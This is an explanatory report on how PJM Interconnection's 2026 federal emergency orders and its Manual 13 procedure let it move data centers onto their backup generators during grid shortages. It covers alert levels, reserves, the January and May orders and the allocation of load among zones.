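# PJM's authority to move data centers off the grid during the July 2026 heat wave

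## How PJM keeps its grid in balance, and what a federal emergency order can do

On June 30, 2026, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorized PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, to direct data centers and other large electricity customers to switch to their own backup generators as a last resort before blackouts. On July 2 and 3, as a heat wave pushed demand to a record, PJM twice warned that it might use this authority, but it never told customers to switch.

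The list of July emergency steps that PJM (2026) compiled for its members includes the two warnings but no instruction to move data centers off the grid. What PJM does and doesn't run helps explain why it needed a cabinet secretary's permission.

### PJM's chain of command

PJM runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. More than 67 million people live in that area, according to the *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC writes the grid's mandatory reliability standards and reviews each season whether every region has enough power. PJM's operators decide which power plants run and keep each line within its safe limit. But PJM owns neither the plants nor the lines, and it has no retail customers. Homes, shops and most data centers deal with a local utility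 or a power supplier.

PJM is the region's balancing authority under NERC's rules, responsible for keeping supply equal to demand in real time. It is also the reliability coordinator, the highest authority over the operation of the region's grid. Its authority over other companies comes from an operating agreement with its members, who include power plant owners, utilities and owners of the high-voltage lines that PJM directs. In its emergency manual, PJM (2026) cites the clause that requires members to comply with "all directives" it issues to manage an emergency. The manual also gives PJM's dispatchers "absolute authority" to order members to cut customers off.

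PJM exercises that authority through other companies rather than by contacting data centers directly. It broadcasts an emergency message to its members' control rooms. Transmission owners pass the message to the electric distribution companies, which run the local wires. For large customers, they also pass it to the load-serving entities, which supply the power those customers buy. One utility often fills several of these roles. PJM's new procedure for backup generators follows the same route, according to its June 2026 summary (PJM, 2026). PJM tells a transmission owner how many megawatts it needs, the transmission owner works with the retail companies, and the large customers switch to their generators within 15 minutes.

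The agreement binds members, but a data center that only buys power from its utility has made no such promise to PJM, and its generators are on its own side of the meter.

### Reserves, demand response and load shedding

PJM expected its demand to peak at about 156 gigawatts (GW) in the summer of 2026. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW). PJM's request for the June order covered sites of 50 MW or more at each connection point, so about twenty of the smallest sites would add up to 1 GW.

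Supply has to match demand at every moment. The grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 cycles a second when a large plant fails, and both frequency and voltage rise when a large block of demand suddenly disconnects. NERC described an event of the second kind on the Eastern Interconnection, the much larger network that includes PJM's grid. About 1,500 MW of demand dropped off, mainly because data centers and similar users had switched themselves to backup generation, and frequency and voltage overshot. A mass switch to backup power can therefore help a grid that is short of supply, but only if the operator knows that it is coming and how large it will be.

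PJM holds reserves, capacity it is not using but can call on quickly, against sudden losses. Primary reserve must respond within 10 minutes, and at least half of it must come from synchronized sources, which are already running in step with the grid. It must be at least as large as the biggest single loss PJM can foresee, such as the failure of one large plant. A wider pool of reserves has 30 minutes to respond. In a May briefing for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, PJM (2026) put the primary requirement for the summer at 3.5 GW and the reserve it wanted to schedule a day ahead at 7.4 GW. Forced outages, in which plants break down without warning, reduce these reserves on the days when PJM needs them most.

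PJM can also reduce demand through demand response, which pays customers to cut their use of the grid. PJM's *July 2 and 3, 2026 Demand Response Operations* (2026) separates customers who cut back when prices make it worthwhile from those in load management, who are paid to commit to cutting whenever PJM calls. A small part of load management consists of sites with their own generators, whose permits allow them to run only once a grid emergency has reached a set level. PJM can call the rest earlier, and they made up 97% of the roughly 7.8 GW it had under contract for the summer. Some customers were therefore already being paid under contract to help the grid with their generators. In June, the Energy Secretary authorized PJM to compel help from customers who had no such contract.

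If paid cuts in demand fall short, PJM can order a voltage reduction, in which utilities lower the voltage on local lines by 5% so that equipment draws slightly less power. Most people don't notice. In its public guide to emergency messages, PJM estimates that this saves 1,700 to 2,000 MW, a little over 1% of a summer peak.

The next step is load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers who have not agreed to it. PJM calls this a manual load dump. PJM divides the cut among the zones that are short of power, in proportion to how short they are. The local companies choose whom to disconnect, and they may rotate the outages so that no group is without power for long. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, PJM would take the new backup generator step after it had used up all available generation and load management, and just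 before it reduced voltage or shed load.

### The three alert levels

Grid operators across North America describe a shortage of supply with a common scale, the Energy Emergency Alert, or EEA.

At EEA 1, the operator has committed every available plant to meeting demand and reserves, and is concerned that it may not be able to maintain those reserves. It has already stopped all power sales to other regions except those it has a firm duty to make. PJM issues this alert together with its Maximum Generation Alert, usually a day ahead, so an EEA 1 is often only a forecast of tight supply the next afternoon.

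At EEA 2, the operator can no longer meet its expected energy needs by ordinary means and has put its emergency plan into effect, but it still holds its minimum reserves. At this level it can use emergency demand response, reduce voltage and ask the public to save electricity.

At EEA 3, the operator cannot keep even the minimum reserves, and load shedding is imminent or under way. Before requesting this level, it must have every available generator online and have called on its demand response. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), which extended the June authority on July 3, quotes these conditions from NERC's standard because the authority depends on them. PJM could turn to backup generators as a last resort before declaring an EEA 3, or during one.

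An operator need not climb the levels in order. If two large plants fail within minutes, it can go straight to EEA 3.

The scale measures capacity emergencies, in which the whole system has too little generation. It is a poor guide to transmission emergencies, in which there is enough power but the lines into one area can't carry it. In a transmission emergency, a city can come close to load shedding while the region around it has power to spare. PJM has a separate set of messages for these emergencies, and these messages do not trigger EEAs, according to a June 2026 revision of PJM's manual. PJM's list of message definitions includes a backup generator warning for each kind of emergency, and both July warnings were for transmission emergencies.

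### Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act

The federal authority behind the June order dates from 1935. Section 202(c), in *Title 16* of the U.S. Code, still assigns it to "the Commission", the federal electricity regulator at the time, but a later law transferred it to the Energy Secretary. The Secretary may use it in wartime, or after finding an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand or by a shortage of electricity, power plants, power lines, or fuel or water for the plants. The section also covers emergencies from "other causes", which gives the Secretary a good deal of discretion. The Secretary can act without a request, notice or a hearing.

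The Secretary can then require temporary connections between facilities, and whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity will best meet the emergency. The text does not mention customers' standby generators, but Wright treats them as generation in his orders. If the companies involved cannot agree on who pays whom, the government can set the terms after a hearing.

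In recent decades, the Energy Department has typically used emergency orders to let power plants exceed their pollution limits for a short time. The shortest case that the Congressional Research Service (2025) found on the department's list was during a Texas heat wave in September 2023, when an order let one coal unit and 16 gas units exceed their limits for four hours on each of two days. The department has also extended orders to cover events lasting more than a year. Records from before 2000 are patchy, but one compilation lists 29 uses, 22 of them connected with World War II.

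In 2015 Congress added the section's first provisions for companies that cannot comply with both an emergency order and an environmental permit. An order that may conflict with federal, state or local environmental law can require operation only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency. It must comply with that law as far as practicable and minimize environmental harm. It expires after 90 days at most, though the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time. Before renewing it, the Secretary must consult the federal agency with expertise in the matter (for air pollution, the Environmental Protection Agency) and either attach the conditions that agency thinks necessary or explain publicly why a condition would defeat the purpose of the order. The section sets no 90-day cap on orders that raise no environmental conflict.

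A company that breaks an environmental rule because it had to comply with the order has not legally violated that rule, so neither regulators nor citizens can sue over it. The protection holds even if a court later throws the order out.

For backup generators, this legal protection matters at least as much as the order to run, because most are diesels and permits often restrict when they may operate. Unlike PJM's operating agreement, an order under section 202(c) therefore offered PJM a legal claim on customers' equipment and protection for those customers if they ran it outside their permits.

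### Supply and demand in the summer of 2026

PJM appeared well supplied going into the summer. NERC put its anticipated reserve margin at 26%, meaning expected supply exceeded forecast peak demand by about a quarter. PJM's own requirement was 18.6%, the level at which it expects a shortage on about one day in ten years. NERC did not place PJM among the regions at elevated risk. *Summer 2026 Assessment* (2026), a staff report from the federal energy regulator, FERC, also found reserves adequate everywhere under normal conditions.

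The 26% figure for normal conditions includes demand response and assumes typical summer weather and no broken plants. With a typical number of plants out of service, NERC's figure for PJM falls to 16.1%. With extreme demand and worse outages, it falls to 3.8%.

PJM's briefing in Pennsylvania included figures for such a day. PJM started with 180.2 GW of capacity and subtracted 12.8 GW for plants out of service and 1.5 GW for firm exports, which left 165.9 GW. Its 90/10 forecast for an extreme day, which demand has a 10% chance of exceeding, was 169.1 GW, more than the plants could supply. Demand response would have to cover the shortfall and preserve the 3.5 GW of primary reserve.

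| Conditions on a day of 169.1 GW demand | Supply before demand response | Demand response needed to keep 3.5 GW in reserve | Shortfall after using all 7.8 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected outages only | 165.9 GW | 6.7 GW | None |
| Little solar power and no wind | 162.0 GW | 10.6 GW | 2.8 GW |
| Largest failure of gas supply | 161.2 GW | 11.4 GW | 3.6 GW |
| Both together | 157.3 GW | 15.3 GW | 7.5 GW |

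Even in the mildest of these cases, PJM would use most of its paid demand response just to keep the grid in balance. In the others, it planned to call on power plants' emergency output and buy power from its neighbors, if they had any to sell, before taking harsher steps.

PJM's executives put data centers first among the causes. In PJM's May 7 announcement of its summer outlook, its head of operations, Michael Bryson, said that growth driven by data centers was outpacing new generation (PJM, 2026). The totals in the Pennsylvania briefing fit that account, since the forecast peak rose by 2.4 GW between the summers of 2025 and 2026 while installed capacity rose by 1.0 GW. NERC's long-term assessment, which the Department of Energy quotes in its July 3 order, also lists data centers as the main driver of PJM's growth in demand, ahead of electrification and manufacturing. It attributes the problems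 on the supply side to retiring plants and delayed projects.

Still, NERC's summer report credits better load forecasts and progress on planned plants with improving PJM's margin over earlier assessments. *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid* (Wittenberg and Storrow, 2026) reported on July 1 that PJM expected a peak of about 166 GW the next day, some 10 GW above its May forecast for the whole summer. Data centers cannot explain that increase, because 10 GW of them could not have been built in two months. A PJM spokesman, Daniel Lockwood, attributed the high estimates to the temperature. But data centers' steady demand had already raised the load that air conditioning added to, and had used up margin that PJM would otherwise have had on a very hot day.

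Regional totals also don't show where the power has to go. PJM found no reliability concerns in its transmission study for the summer, even at 169 GW. But in a review of hot days in May, PJM (2026) listed limited transmission into three zones among its challenges. The zones are those of Baltimore Gas and Electric, Pepco around Washington, and Dominion in Virginia, home to the country's densest cluster of data centers. Both findings can be right, because owners take lines and plants out of service for repair in May. But PJM also noted in the review that losing one critical generator or line serving those zones would have forced it to use the backup generators, under an order it already held that month.

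## January to May 2026: the first orders on data center backup generators

On December 2, 2025, seven weeks before he offered backup generators to grid operators, Energy Secretary Chris Wright complained at a natural gas industry forum in Washington that the country had 35 GW of them sitting idle and "you can't turn them on". He wanted to run them for a few hours a year (Dabbs, 2025, *Wright floats backup generators as grid fix*), and the administration presented the idea as a way to lower electricity bills. Wright blamed "emissions rules or whatever". One such rule limits some backup engines to 50 hours a year outside emergencies, according to Argus Media's *US to 'unleash' 35GW of backup power* (2025).

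In January a winter storm gave Wright a narrower use for the generators, and section 202(c) gave him the means.

### Wright's letter of January 22

Winter Storm Fern brought snow and ice to much of the eastern United States in late January, followed by a week of severe cold. On January 22, as the storm approached, Wright wrote to the country's reliability coordinators and balancing authorities. PJM is both in its region. Under his letter, the Department of Energy's *Leveraging Backup Generation Facilities During Energy Emergencies* (2026), an operator that expected an emergency had only to notify the department, "even merely by phone call". Wright would review the facts and, if he agreed, authorize the operator to direct backup generators to run as a last resort before an EEA 3.

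Wright thought it inappropriate to call on sites such as hospitals and military bases early. He left operators to work out with the other sites which generators should run first.

The Department of Energy had a draft order ready that day, according to its announcement, *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026). This helps explain how quickly orders followed. In a later fact sheet, *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms*, the department counted fifteen emergency orders of all kinds in one week and said each took just under five hours to issue on average.

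### The estimate of 35 GW

Wright wrote in the letter that "tens of gigawatts" of backup generation were available, and the department said in its announcement that more than 35 GW was unused nationwide. Neither document gives a source or a breakdown by region. Dabbs had asked for the data in December and received no reply. Utility Dive, a trade publication, also got no immediate answer to its questions in January.

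The main challenge to the number came from the research firm Capstone, whose analysts found about 9 GW in data from the US Energy Information Administration, Utility Dive reported. Even that total included units owned by utilities and independent power producers, and some of the capacity was already enrolled in demand response.

Other evidence supports a higher count than Capstone's. Peter Adams, an environmental engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, found documentation suggesting at least 35 GW of diesel generators at data centers alone, but he cautioned in an article republished by The Laconia Daily Sun that comprehensive data is hard to find. Ann Bennett of the Sierra Club's Virginia chapter put the number of generators at data centers in that state at about 10,000, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*. Even at 1 MW each, they would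 total 10 GW, more than Capstone found in the whole country. So 35 GW is a plausible total for existing generators, though the department never showed how it calculated that figure.

A data center that switches to its backup generators relieves the grid only of the power it was drawing at that moment, so spare generators on the site add nothing. The switch helps even if the generators have no grid connection, so Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen overstated the problem when he objected that most of the units lack one and therefore can't help in an emergency. Slocum also criticized a lack of coordination, and comments by PJM's spokesman, Jeffrey Shields, supported him on that point. On January 29, three days after PJM received its order, Shields told Utility Dive that PJM was "still working out who has backup generation", how quickly the sites could switch to it and how they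 were connected.

### PJM's order during Winter Storm Fern

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of that state's grid, was the first operator to take up the offer and received its order on January 24. PJM asked for one on January 26. In *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, Bryson (2026) cited strains on fuel supplies and forecast demand of about 138 GW that evening and 147 GW the next morning, above PJM's winter record of 143.7 GW.

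Bryson asked for authority over data centers "specifically identified by the Department" as having backup generation, so he evidently expected the Department to tell PJM which sites had it.

Wright signed the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* at 6:58 that evening. It covered more customers than Bryson had asked for but identified none of them. The order set no minimum size and applied to backup generation, including batteries, at data centers and "other large load industrial and commercial customer sites". It exempted generators that serve critical needs, such as those at hospitals, 911 call centers, water treatment plants and gas pipelines. PJM had to send the department a list of the generators within a day of directing any site to switch to them.

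The order bound the generators' owners as well as PJM. On January 29, in its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026), PJM told data centers and other large customers that the order was mandatory and that they should discuss it with their account representatives at their utilities. PJM also warned that an EEA 2 and an EEA 3 could quickly follow a call for demand response. The notice came with the first draft of the procedure that PJM revised in June.

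Capstone's analysts doubted that the orders would work and called them "a political tactic". They argued that operators had no mechanism for dispatching the generators, and that owners outside existing demand response programs would earn no revenue by taking part. PJM's draft procedure described such a mechanism, but PJM did not have to use it.

Owners also had reason to worry about their air permits. On January 26 the Environmental Protection Agency stated that running under such an order would count as emergency operation and so would not use up the 50 hours. Many permits have other limits, often averaged over twelve months. On February 4, in the Department of Energy's *Order Granting Rehearing* (2026), Wright confirmed that hours, fuel and emissions under any of the winter's orders would not count toward those limits either. He was answering a question from the power company NRG Energy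 about power plants, but he also applied the answer to PJM's backup generator order, which had expired by then.

#### What PJM did instead

PJM never directed a data center to switch to backup generators during the cold. On January 28, Shields told Inside Climate News that PJM had not asked any to do so and did not expect to. In the next day's notice, PJM repeated that it expected to keep the grid running reliably without the new procedure. Those statements came before the cold had ended, but PJM's later review, *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), supports them. The highest alert it lists is an EEA 1, for January 27, and its list of emergency steps does not mention backup generators.

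The weather was milder than PJM had expected. On the morning for which Bryson had forecast 147 GW, effective temperatures were 6°F warmer than PJM had predicted the previous Thursday. Demand over the whole period peaked at 140 GW, on January 29. PJM had enough power to sell up to 3,000 MW of emergency energy to the grid operator to its west on January 24, and 400 MW to a South Carolina utility from January 31 to February 2.

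PJM called on paid demand response for several hours on January 25 because of limits on local power lines in the Baltimore Gas and Electric, Pepco and Dominion zones. These zones were short of transmission again in May.

PJM also used an emergency order separate from the one on backup generators. Order No. 202-26-2, issued on January 25, let ordinary power plants exceed their permit limits. Under it, 39 generating units at 15 plants exceeded those limits for a combined 1,035 hours.

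Some data centers may still have run their generators that week for their own reasons, but none did so on PJM's instructions. Virginia does not require them to report it, and a spokeswoman for the state's environmental regulator told Inside Climate News that the agency did not know how many diesel generators had run during the storm.

#### When the January order expired

Wright's original order ran until 11:59 p.m. on January 31. On January 29, Bryson (2026), in *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Orders*, asked for two more days on both of PJM's orders. He forecast peaks of only about 130 GW for February 1 and 2, but February 2 would be the region's eleventh straight day below freezing, and he was concerned about fuel stocks and worn equipment. Wright agreed, and the Department of Energy's web page for the order, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), lists the extension as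 Order No. 202-26-06A, dated January 29. PJM therefore held the authority until 11:59 p.m. on February 2. Documents that give January 31 as the end date describe the order before its extension.

### The other regions, and the generators that ran in Florida

Wright issued similar orders for Texas and the Carolinas, and somewhat different ones for Florida, where a cold snap arrived at the end of January. The department reported backup generator use only in Florida.

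| Region | Operator or utility | In force | Use of backup generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | ERCOT | January 24 to 27 | None reported |
| PJM | PJM | January 26 to February 2 | None |
| Carolinas | Duke Energy's two utilities | January 26 to February 3 | None reported |
| Florida | Florida Municipal Power Agency, Lakeland Electric, Orlando Utilities Commission | From January 31; the first two orders ended on February 3 and 6 | About 300 MW on February 2 |

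The Florida figure comes from the department's fact sheet, in which officials wrote that more than 100 local entities used backup power under the orders on February 2. They added that, according to a Florida utility, hundreds of Publix grocery stores had run their generators during the winter storm, but they did not mention any data centers. The American Public Power Association (2026) also wrote in May that backup generation had run in Florida under three orders, but gave no figures of its own.

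The fact sheet's title presents it as an account of blackouts prevented and lives saved, and it has a separate section on backup generation. The department therefore had good reason to publicize other cases, and would probably have included Texas or the Carolinas if generators had also run there on a large scale.

Florida's orders also worked differently from PJM's. The order for the Florida Municipal Power Agency, which supplies city-owned utilities, authorized certain backup units to run at full output despite their permit limits. The Department of Energy's web page for that order, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), shows that the agency filed an exhibit on its backup generators with its request and updated the exhibit the next day. PJM, by contrast, was still trying to find out which customers in its region had generators. Florida's experience is therefore weak evidence that PJM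 could have moved large data centers off its grid at short notice.

In the same fact sheet, officials called the backup orders "the largest demand response program in American history". That can only refer to the generators the orders nominally made available, because the 300 MW that ran in Florida is about 4% of the paid demand response that PJM alone had under contract for the summer.

### The May heat wave and a second order for PJM

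PJM made its next request in mid-May, when temperatures in parts of the region rose into the nineties while many plants and lines were still out of service during the spring repair season. On May 17, in a second *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, Bryson (2026) told Wright that PJM expected 40,400 MW of generation to be out of service the next day. PJM had reported about 24,300 MW of outages during the January cold.

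The forecast peak was about 135 GW, 12 GW below the forecast that had prompted the January request. Even so, PJM expected to have less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the peak and could not meet its day-ahead reserve requirement. It had already recalled as many plants and lines from maintenance as it could, and had issued an EEA 1.

Bryson was also worried about getting power into the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones, and he asked for wider authority than he had in January. He wanted PJM to be able to use backup generators in local as well as regional emergencies, and when it risked breaching an Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit. These limits protect the wider grid against failures that could spread. He no longer relied on the department to identify the data centers. He also asked Wright to state expressly that transmission owners and electric distribution companies could disconnect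 data centers from utility power, so that the sites would transfer to their generators automatically. This would have let a utility make the switch itself, without waiting for a data center to comply.

Wright granted the request on May 18, but changed its wording. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) allowed PJM to call on transmission owners and distribution companies to "implement this order as needed", without mentioning disconnection. Wright summarized Bryson's request about local emergencies and operating limits, but the binding part of the order kept January's condition that PJM could use the generators only as a last resort before an EEA 3, or during one. A utility that disconnected a data center against its will would have had to argue that "as needed" covered doing so.

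Wright also left out a sentence in the January order that still required owners to pay any fees and buy any allowances for their emissions. He kept the claim about "tens of gigawatts" of backup generation word for word, again without citing a source.

Demand peaked at 136,222 MW at 5 p.m. on May 19, PJM's second-highest May peak in more than a decade. PJM got through the three days with paid demand response, using about 710 MW in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones and 110 MW around Columbus, Ohio, where a transmission outage had overburdened other lines. Thunderstorms broke the heat on the afternoon of May 20.

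PJM did not use the backup generators, although *Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026), a review of the three days, includes the federal order in a chart of emergency procedures. Dajewski, a senior manager in PJM's control room operations, treated the order as a fallback for the loss of a critical generator or line, and no such loss occurred.

PJM still came much closer to a shortage in May than in January, when it had power to sell. Demand in May was about 20 GW below the peak PJM was forecasting for the summer, and Dajewski warned that reserves during the maintenance season were continuing to decline. The May order expired at 11:59 p.m. on May 20, so PJM would need a new one before it could call on backup generators in the summer.

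## June 2026: the procedure for moving large loads onto their own generators

On June 24, 2026, six days before Wright signed the summer's order, a committee of PJM's members endorsed a written procedure for moving data centers onto their own generators. PJM put it in Attachment O of Manual 13, its emergency rulebook, in revision 98. It replaced the January draft, which PJM had never had to use.

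Attachment O applies to "large loads" but sets no minimum size. Until NERC adopts a definition, PJM uses "large loads" and "data centers" interchangeably.

### From the January draft to the June vote

At the start of spring 2026, PJM did not know how much demand it could move onto backup generators. On April 9, Kevin Hatch, who was then in charge of Manual 13, asked members how many megawatts could switch in each zone that had large loads with backup generators (Hatch 2026, *Manual 13 Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure Summer Prep*). He asked them to report by May 12 and to specify how much could switch immediately, within 30 minutes, within an hour, or only after more than an hour.

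None of those time bands matches the 15 minutes in the final procedure. For example, 500 MW could be listed for a zone in the 30-minute band without showing how much of it would be ready in 15 minutes.

Hatch also planned to have operators simulate the transfer to backup generation during PJM's summer emergency drill, scheduled for May 19. The drill's script, PJM's *2026 Summer Emergency Procedures Drill* (2026), does not include that step. The step belongs between two messages in the script's timetable, after dispatchers call on every remaining power source at 11:15 a.m. and before they warn of load shedding at 11:25.

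May 19 was also the middle day of the May heat wave. PJM issued an EEA 1 for its whole region at 5 p.m. on May 18, so operators would have had to run the drill while managing the risk of a real shortage. The script gave May 27 as a fallback date. PJM's *Meeting Minutes, Dispatcher Training Subcommittee* (2026) list both dates and mention an update on the drill, but do not record when it took place. These documents leave it unclear whether anyone rehearsed the switch before the summer.

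#### Who makes the switch

Over three weeks in May, PJM met several times with transmission owners and power plant owners to revise the text. Under an earlier draft, utilities would have disconnected large loads from the grid, either remotely or by sending staff to do it by hand, and the sites' generators would then have started automatically. PJM rewrote those passages so that utilities pass on the instruction and the large loads switch to their own generators.

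The change matches Wright's May order, which left out the express permission to disconnect data centers, though Bryson had wanted it. The change also makes PJM dependent on the data centers' cooperation. The final attachment has no step for a site that fails to switch to its own generators, although a local utility could still cut that site off later, during load shedding.

Duquesne Light, the utility in Pittsburgh, told PJM that it was unclear which large loads counted, and PJM responded with its note equating large loads with data centers. Duquesne Light also asked PJM to include a table of the megawatts each transmission owner could move. PJM declined because it expected the figures to change with each event.

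#### The vote

PJM's Operating Committee approved revision 98 on June 4, with 12 objections and no abstentions (PJM, *Minutes, Operating Committee*, 2026). The Markets and Reliability Committee, which had put off the matter in May, endorsed the revision by acclamation on June 24, with one objection and no abstentions (PJM, *Minutes, Markets & Reliability Committee*, 2026).

The committee endorsed revision 98 at first reading, which was faster than usual. Three other manual changes first presented that day had to wait for a vote until the next meeting, on July 28. If revision 98 had also waited, PJM would have had only its January draft for most of July.

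PJM also moved the effective date forward from July 23 to June 24. Dajewski's slides for the June 24 meeting still gave the later date, but PJM's *Executive Summary Manual Changes* (2026) gives June 24 for the first reading, the vote and the effective date. The manual itself has an approval date of June 25, a day after it took effect.

The votes are weak evidence of members' views on the backup generator procedure, because they covered the whole revision and neither set of minutes records the objectors' names or reasons.

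PJM also added a Capacity Advisory, a notice it can issue up to five days before it expects supply to run close to demand. Its older alerts depend largely on temperature, and it had begun to see shortages on days that were not hot or cold enough to trigger them. The advisory gives utilities and plant owners more time to prepare, but it does not by itself call on anyone's generators.

### Why the attachment has no effect without an order

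At a special meeting on June 1, Dajewski (2026) explained in *Manual 13, Emergency Operations* that the federal order adds an exemption, so the hours generators run in an emergency do not count toward their annual limits. The order also authorizes PJM to call on transmission owners and distribution companies to put the generators to use.

PJM's manual, which its members approve by vote, cannot change an air permit or bind a data center that is not a member. Attachment O therefore applies only if PJM requests an order and the Energy Department grants it. Three days later, Dajewski told the Operating Committee that the attachment was "not a standing Emergency Procedure" but an additional action to prevent or reduce load shedding once an order was in place. He added that transmission owners had asked for clear directions in case another order came.

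Without an order, PJM could still use all its other emergency measures, including load shedding. A data center that lost power that way would start its generators as it would in any outage. An order lets PJM ask the data center to leave the grid first, which may spare other customers from losing power.

Before a shortage, PJM notifies the department when it issues or expects an EEA 1, foresees a possible EEA 3, and thinks it will need an order. It also posts a public notice that it may ask for one, which gives utilities time to contact their large customers before the department issues the order. In a capacity emergency, PJM must post that notice no later than its alert that primary reserves may run short. When the order arrives, PJM notifies the transmission owners directly.

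### The steps in a capacity emergency

When the whole system has too little generation, PJM follows this sequence:

1. The day before, PJM issues a Maximum Generation Emergency/Load Management Alert together with an EEA 1, and notifies the Energy Department. Transmission owners alert the distribution companies and load-serving entities, which advise large loads that they may need their generators.
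2. On the day, PJM calls on paid demand response, starting with the part it can use before an emergency. It asks the public to save electricity and declares an EEA 2. It also tells the department whether it expects to fall below its primary reserve requirement, which would mean an EEA 3.
3. PJM works through its other emergency measures as far as the Deploy All Resources Action, which calls for all remaining generation and demand response at once. It holds back voltage reduction.
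4. PJM issues the Emergency Use of Back-up Generators Warning. It tells the affected transmission owners how many megawatts of large load it expects to move. They report how much can switch within 15 minutes, and work with the retail companies to get the sites ready.
5. PJM issues the Action, again with an amount in megawatts. The transmission owners pass it to the distribution companies and load-serving entities, which tell the large loads to switch. The sites should be running on their own generators within 15 minutes of PJM's message.
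6. As it issues the Action, PJM also issues a Manual Load Dump Warning and declares an EEA 3.
7. If the relief is not enough, PJM reduces voltage.
8. As the final step, PJM orders load shedding.

PJM sends the Warning and the Action through its All-Call system, which telephones many control rooms at once. The message must then pass through at least one other company, and often two, before it reaches the people who can start the generators.

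Step 3 holds back voltage reduction because PJM counts the relief from it as part of its reserves. Lowering the voltage early would use up reserves that PJM was keeping in case a large plant suddenly failed. The backup generators are therefore a last resort only in that they come after all available generation and paid demand response. Data centers would leave the grid before anyone else had to accept even a slight drop in voltage.

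The affected sites have only 15 minutes to switch to their generators because PJM calls on them so late in the sequence. Dajewski described the Action as the last step before an EEA 3 and said the sites had to switch within that time "to avoid residential load shed". In the final manual, PJM issues the Action and the EEA 3 together, so it would already be warning of blackouts while it waited for the sites to switch.

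According to the American Public Power Association, the Action requires large loads "to be prepared to move" within 15 minutes. The introduction to Attachment O has similar wording, but the attachment's steps call for sites to be operating on their generators by then.

The manual also allows PJM to escalate quickly and issue some steps simultaneously. If several plants failed within minutes, a data center might receive the Warning with the Action or just before it, and would have little notice beyond the previous day's alert.

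### The steps in a transmission emergency

In a transmission emergency, PJM has to bring the flow on a particular line or transformer back within its limit, or keep the voltage in an area from falling too low. Both warnings it issued in July were of this type. PJM follows a sequence similar to the one for a capacity emergency, but directs it at the affected area.

The day before, PJM issues a local alert for generation and another for load management, and notifies the Energy Department. It bases any public notice of a possible 202(c) request on its study of the next day's power flows. In a capacity emergency, it would use projected reserves instead.

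On the day, PJM calls on demand response and appeals to the public, but only in the affected zones. It then works through its transmission measures, including the transmission version of the Deploy All Resources Action, before issuing the backup generator Warning to the affected transmission owners. If PJM still needs relief, it issues the backup generator Action. At the same time, it warns of load shedding in the area. The messages reach the data centers by the same route, and the sites have the same 15 minutes to respond.

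In revision 98, PJM removed several measures from the transmission procedures, including canceling exports and seeking emergency offers of power, because those measures address a shortage of generation. More power from elsewhere does not help if the lines into an area are already full, and it can make an overload worse. A data center inside the area can help by running its own generators, which replace power that those lines would otherwise carry.

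These steps do not trigger an EEA, but the January and May orders made any use of the generators conditional on an EEA 3. PJM had therefore written a detailed procedure for a kind of emergency that those orders did not clearly cover.

### How PJM divides the megawatts among zones

PJM decides how much load each zone should move onto generators in much the same way that it divides load shedding. Dajewski presented this similarity as an advantage because PJM and the transmission owners already understood the method and practiced it regularly.

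In a capacity emergency, the control room's software identifies the zones that are short of power and calculates each one's shortage. PJM divides the total load to be moved onto generators among those zones in proportion to their shortages. It uses all the large loads in those zones that can switch in time before turning to zones with spare power.

In a hypothetical example, zone A is short by 1,200 MW, zone B is short by 600 MW, and zone C has a surplus of 900 MW. Together they are 900 MW short, so PJM wants to move 900 MW of large load.

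| Invented zone | Position | Share of the 900 MW | Load able to switch in 15 minutes | Amount PJM calls on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short by 1,200 MW | 600 MW | 450 MW | 450 MW |
| B | Short by 600 MW | 300 MW | 400 MW | 400 MW |
| C | 900 MW to spare | None | 500 MW | 50 MW |

Zone A accounts for two-thirds of the shortage, so its share is 600 MW, but only 450 MW of its large load can switch in time, leaving 150 MW unmet. Zone B can switch 100 MW beyond its own share, and zone C supplies the last 50 MW. Attachment O does not specify how PJM would move an unmet share from A to B. The example assumes that PJM would do so because it must exhaust both zones before calling on C.

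In a transmission emergency, a site's location matters more than the supply in its zone. PJM uses a distribution factor, which measures how much a change in demand at a given place changes the flow on an overloaded line.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a line is carrying 1,100 MW against a limit of 1,000 MW. At a data center close to the line's receiving end, the factor is 0.5, so each megawatt that the site takes off the grid reduces the flow by half a megawatt. Farther away, the factor is 0.2. The amount of load that has to switch is the overload divided by the factor:

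- near the line, 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 MW
- farther away, 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500 MW

PJM would therefore get the same relief from moving 200 MW of load at the first location as from moving 500 MW at the second. Even if the region has a lot of backup generation in total, PJM could still get too little relief in one congested area.

### What a data center does in the 15 minutes

Large data centers already have equipment to make this switch during grid outages. The servers draw power through an uninterruptible power supply, a set of batteries and electronics that takes over within a fraction of a second when the utility's voltage drops. The batteries usually last only a few minutes. In that time, the diesel generators start, typically within seconds, and a transfer switch moves the building's supply from the utility line to the generators.

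The data center could switch to its generators more easily under PJM's Action because utility power would still be available. Staff could start the generators first, check that they were running steadily and transfer the building in sections. If one generator failed to start, they could leave its section on the grid while they fixed the fault or brought in a spare.

Many transfer switches disconnect from the utility before they connect to the generators, leaving a short gap in power that the batteries cover. Cooling equipment often has no battery supply, so it may stop and restart. Other switches avoid the gap by briefly connecting the generators to the grid before disconnecting from the utility. The generators must be precisely synchronized with the grid, and the utility has to approve this setup.

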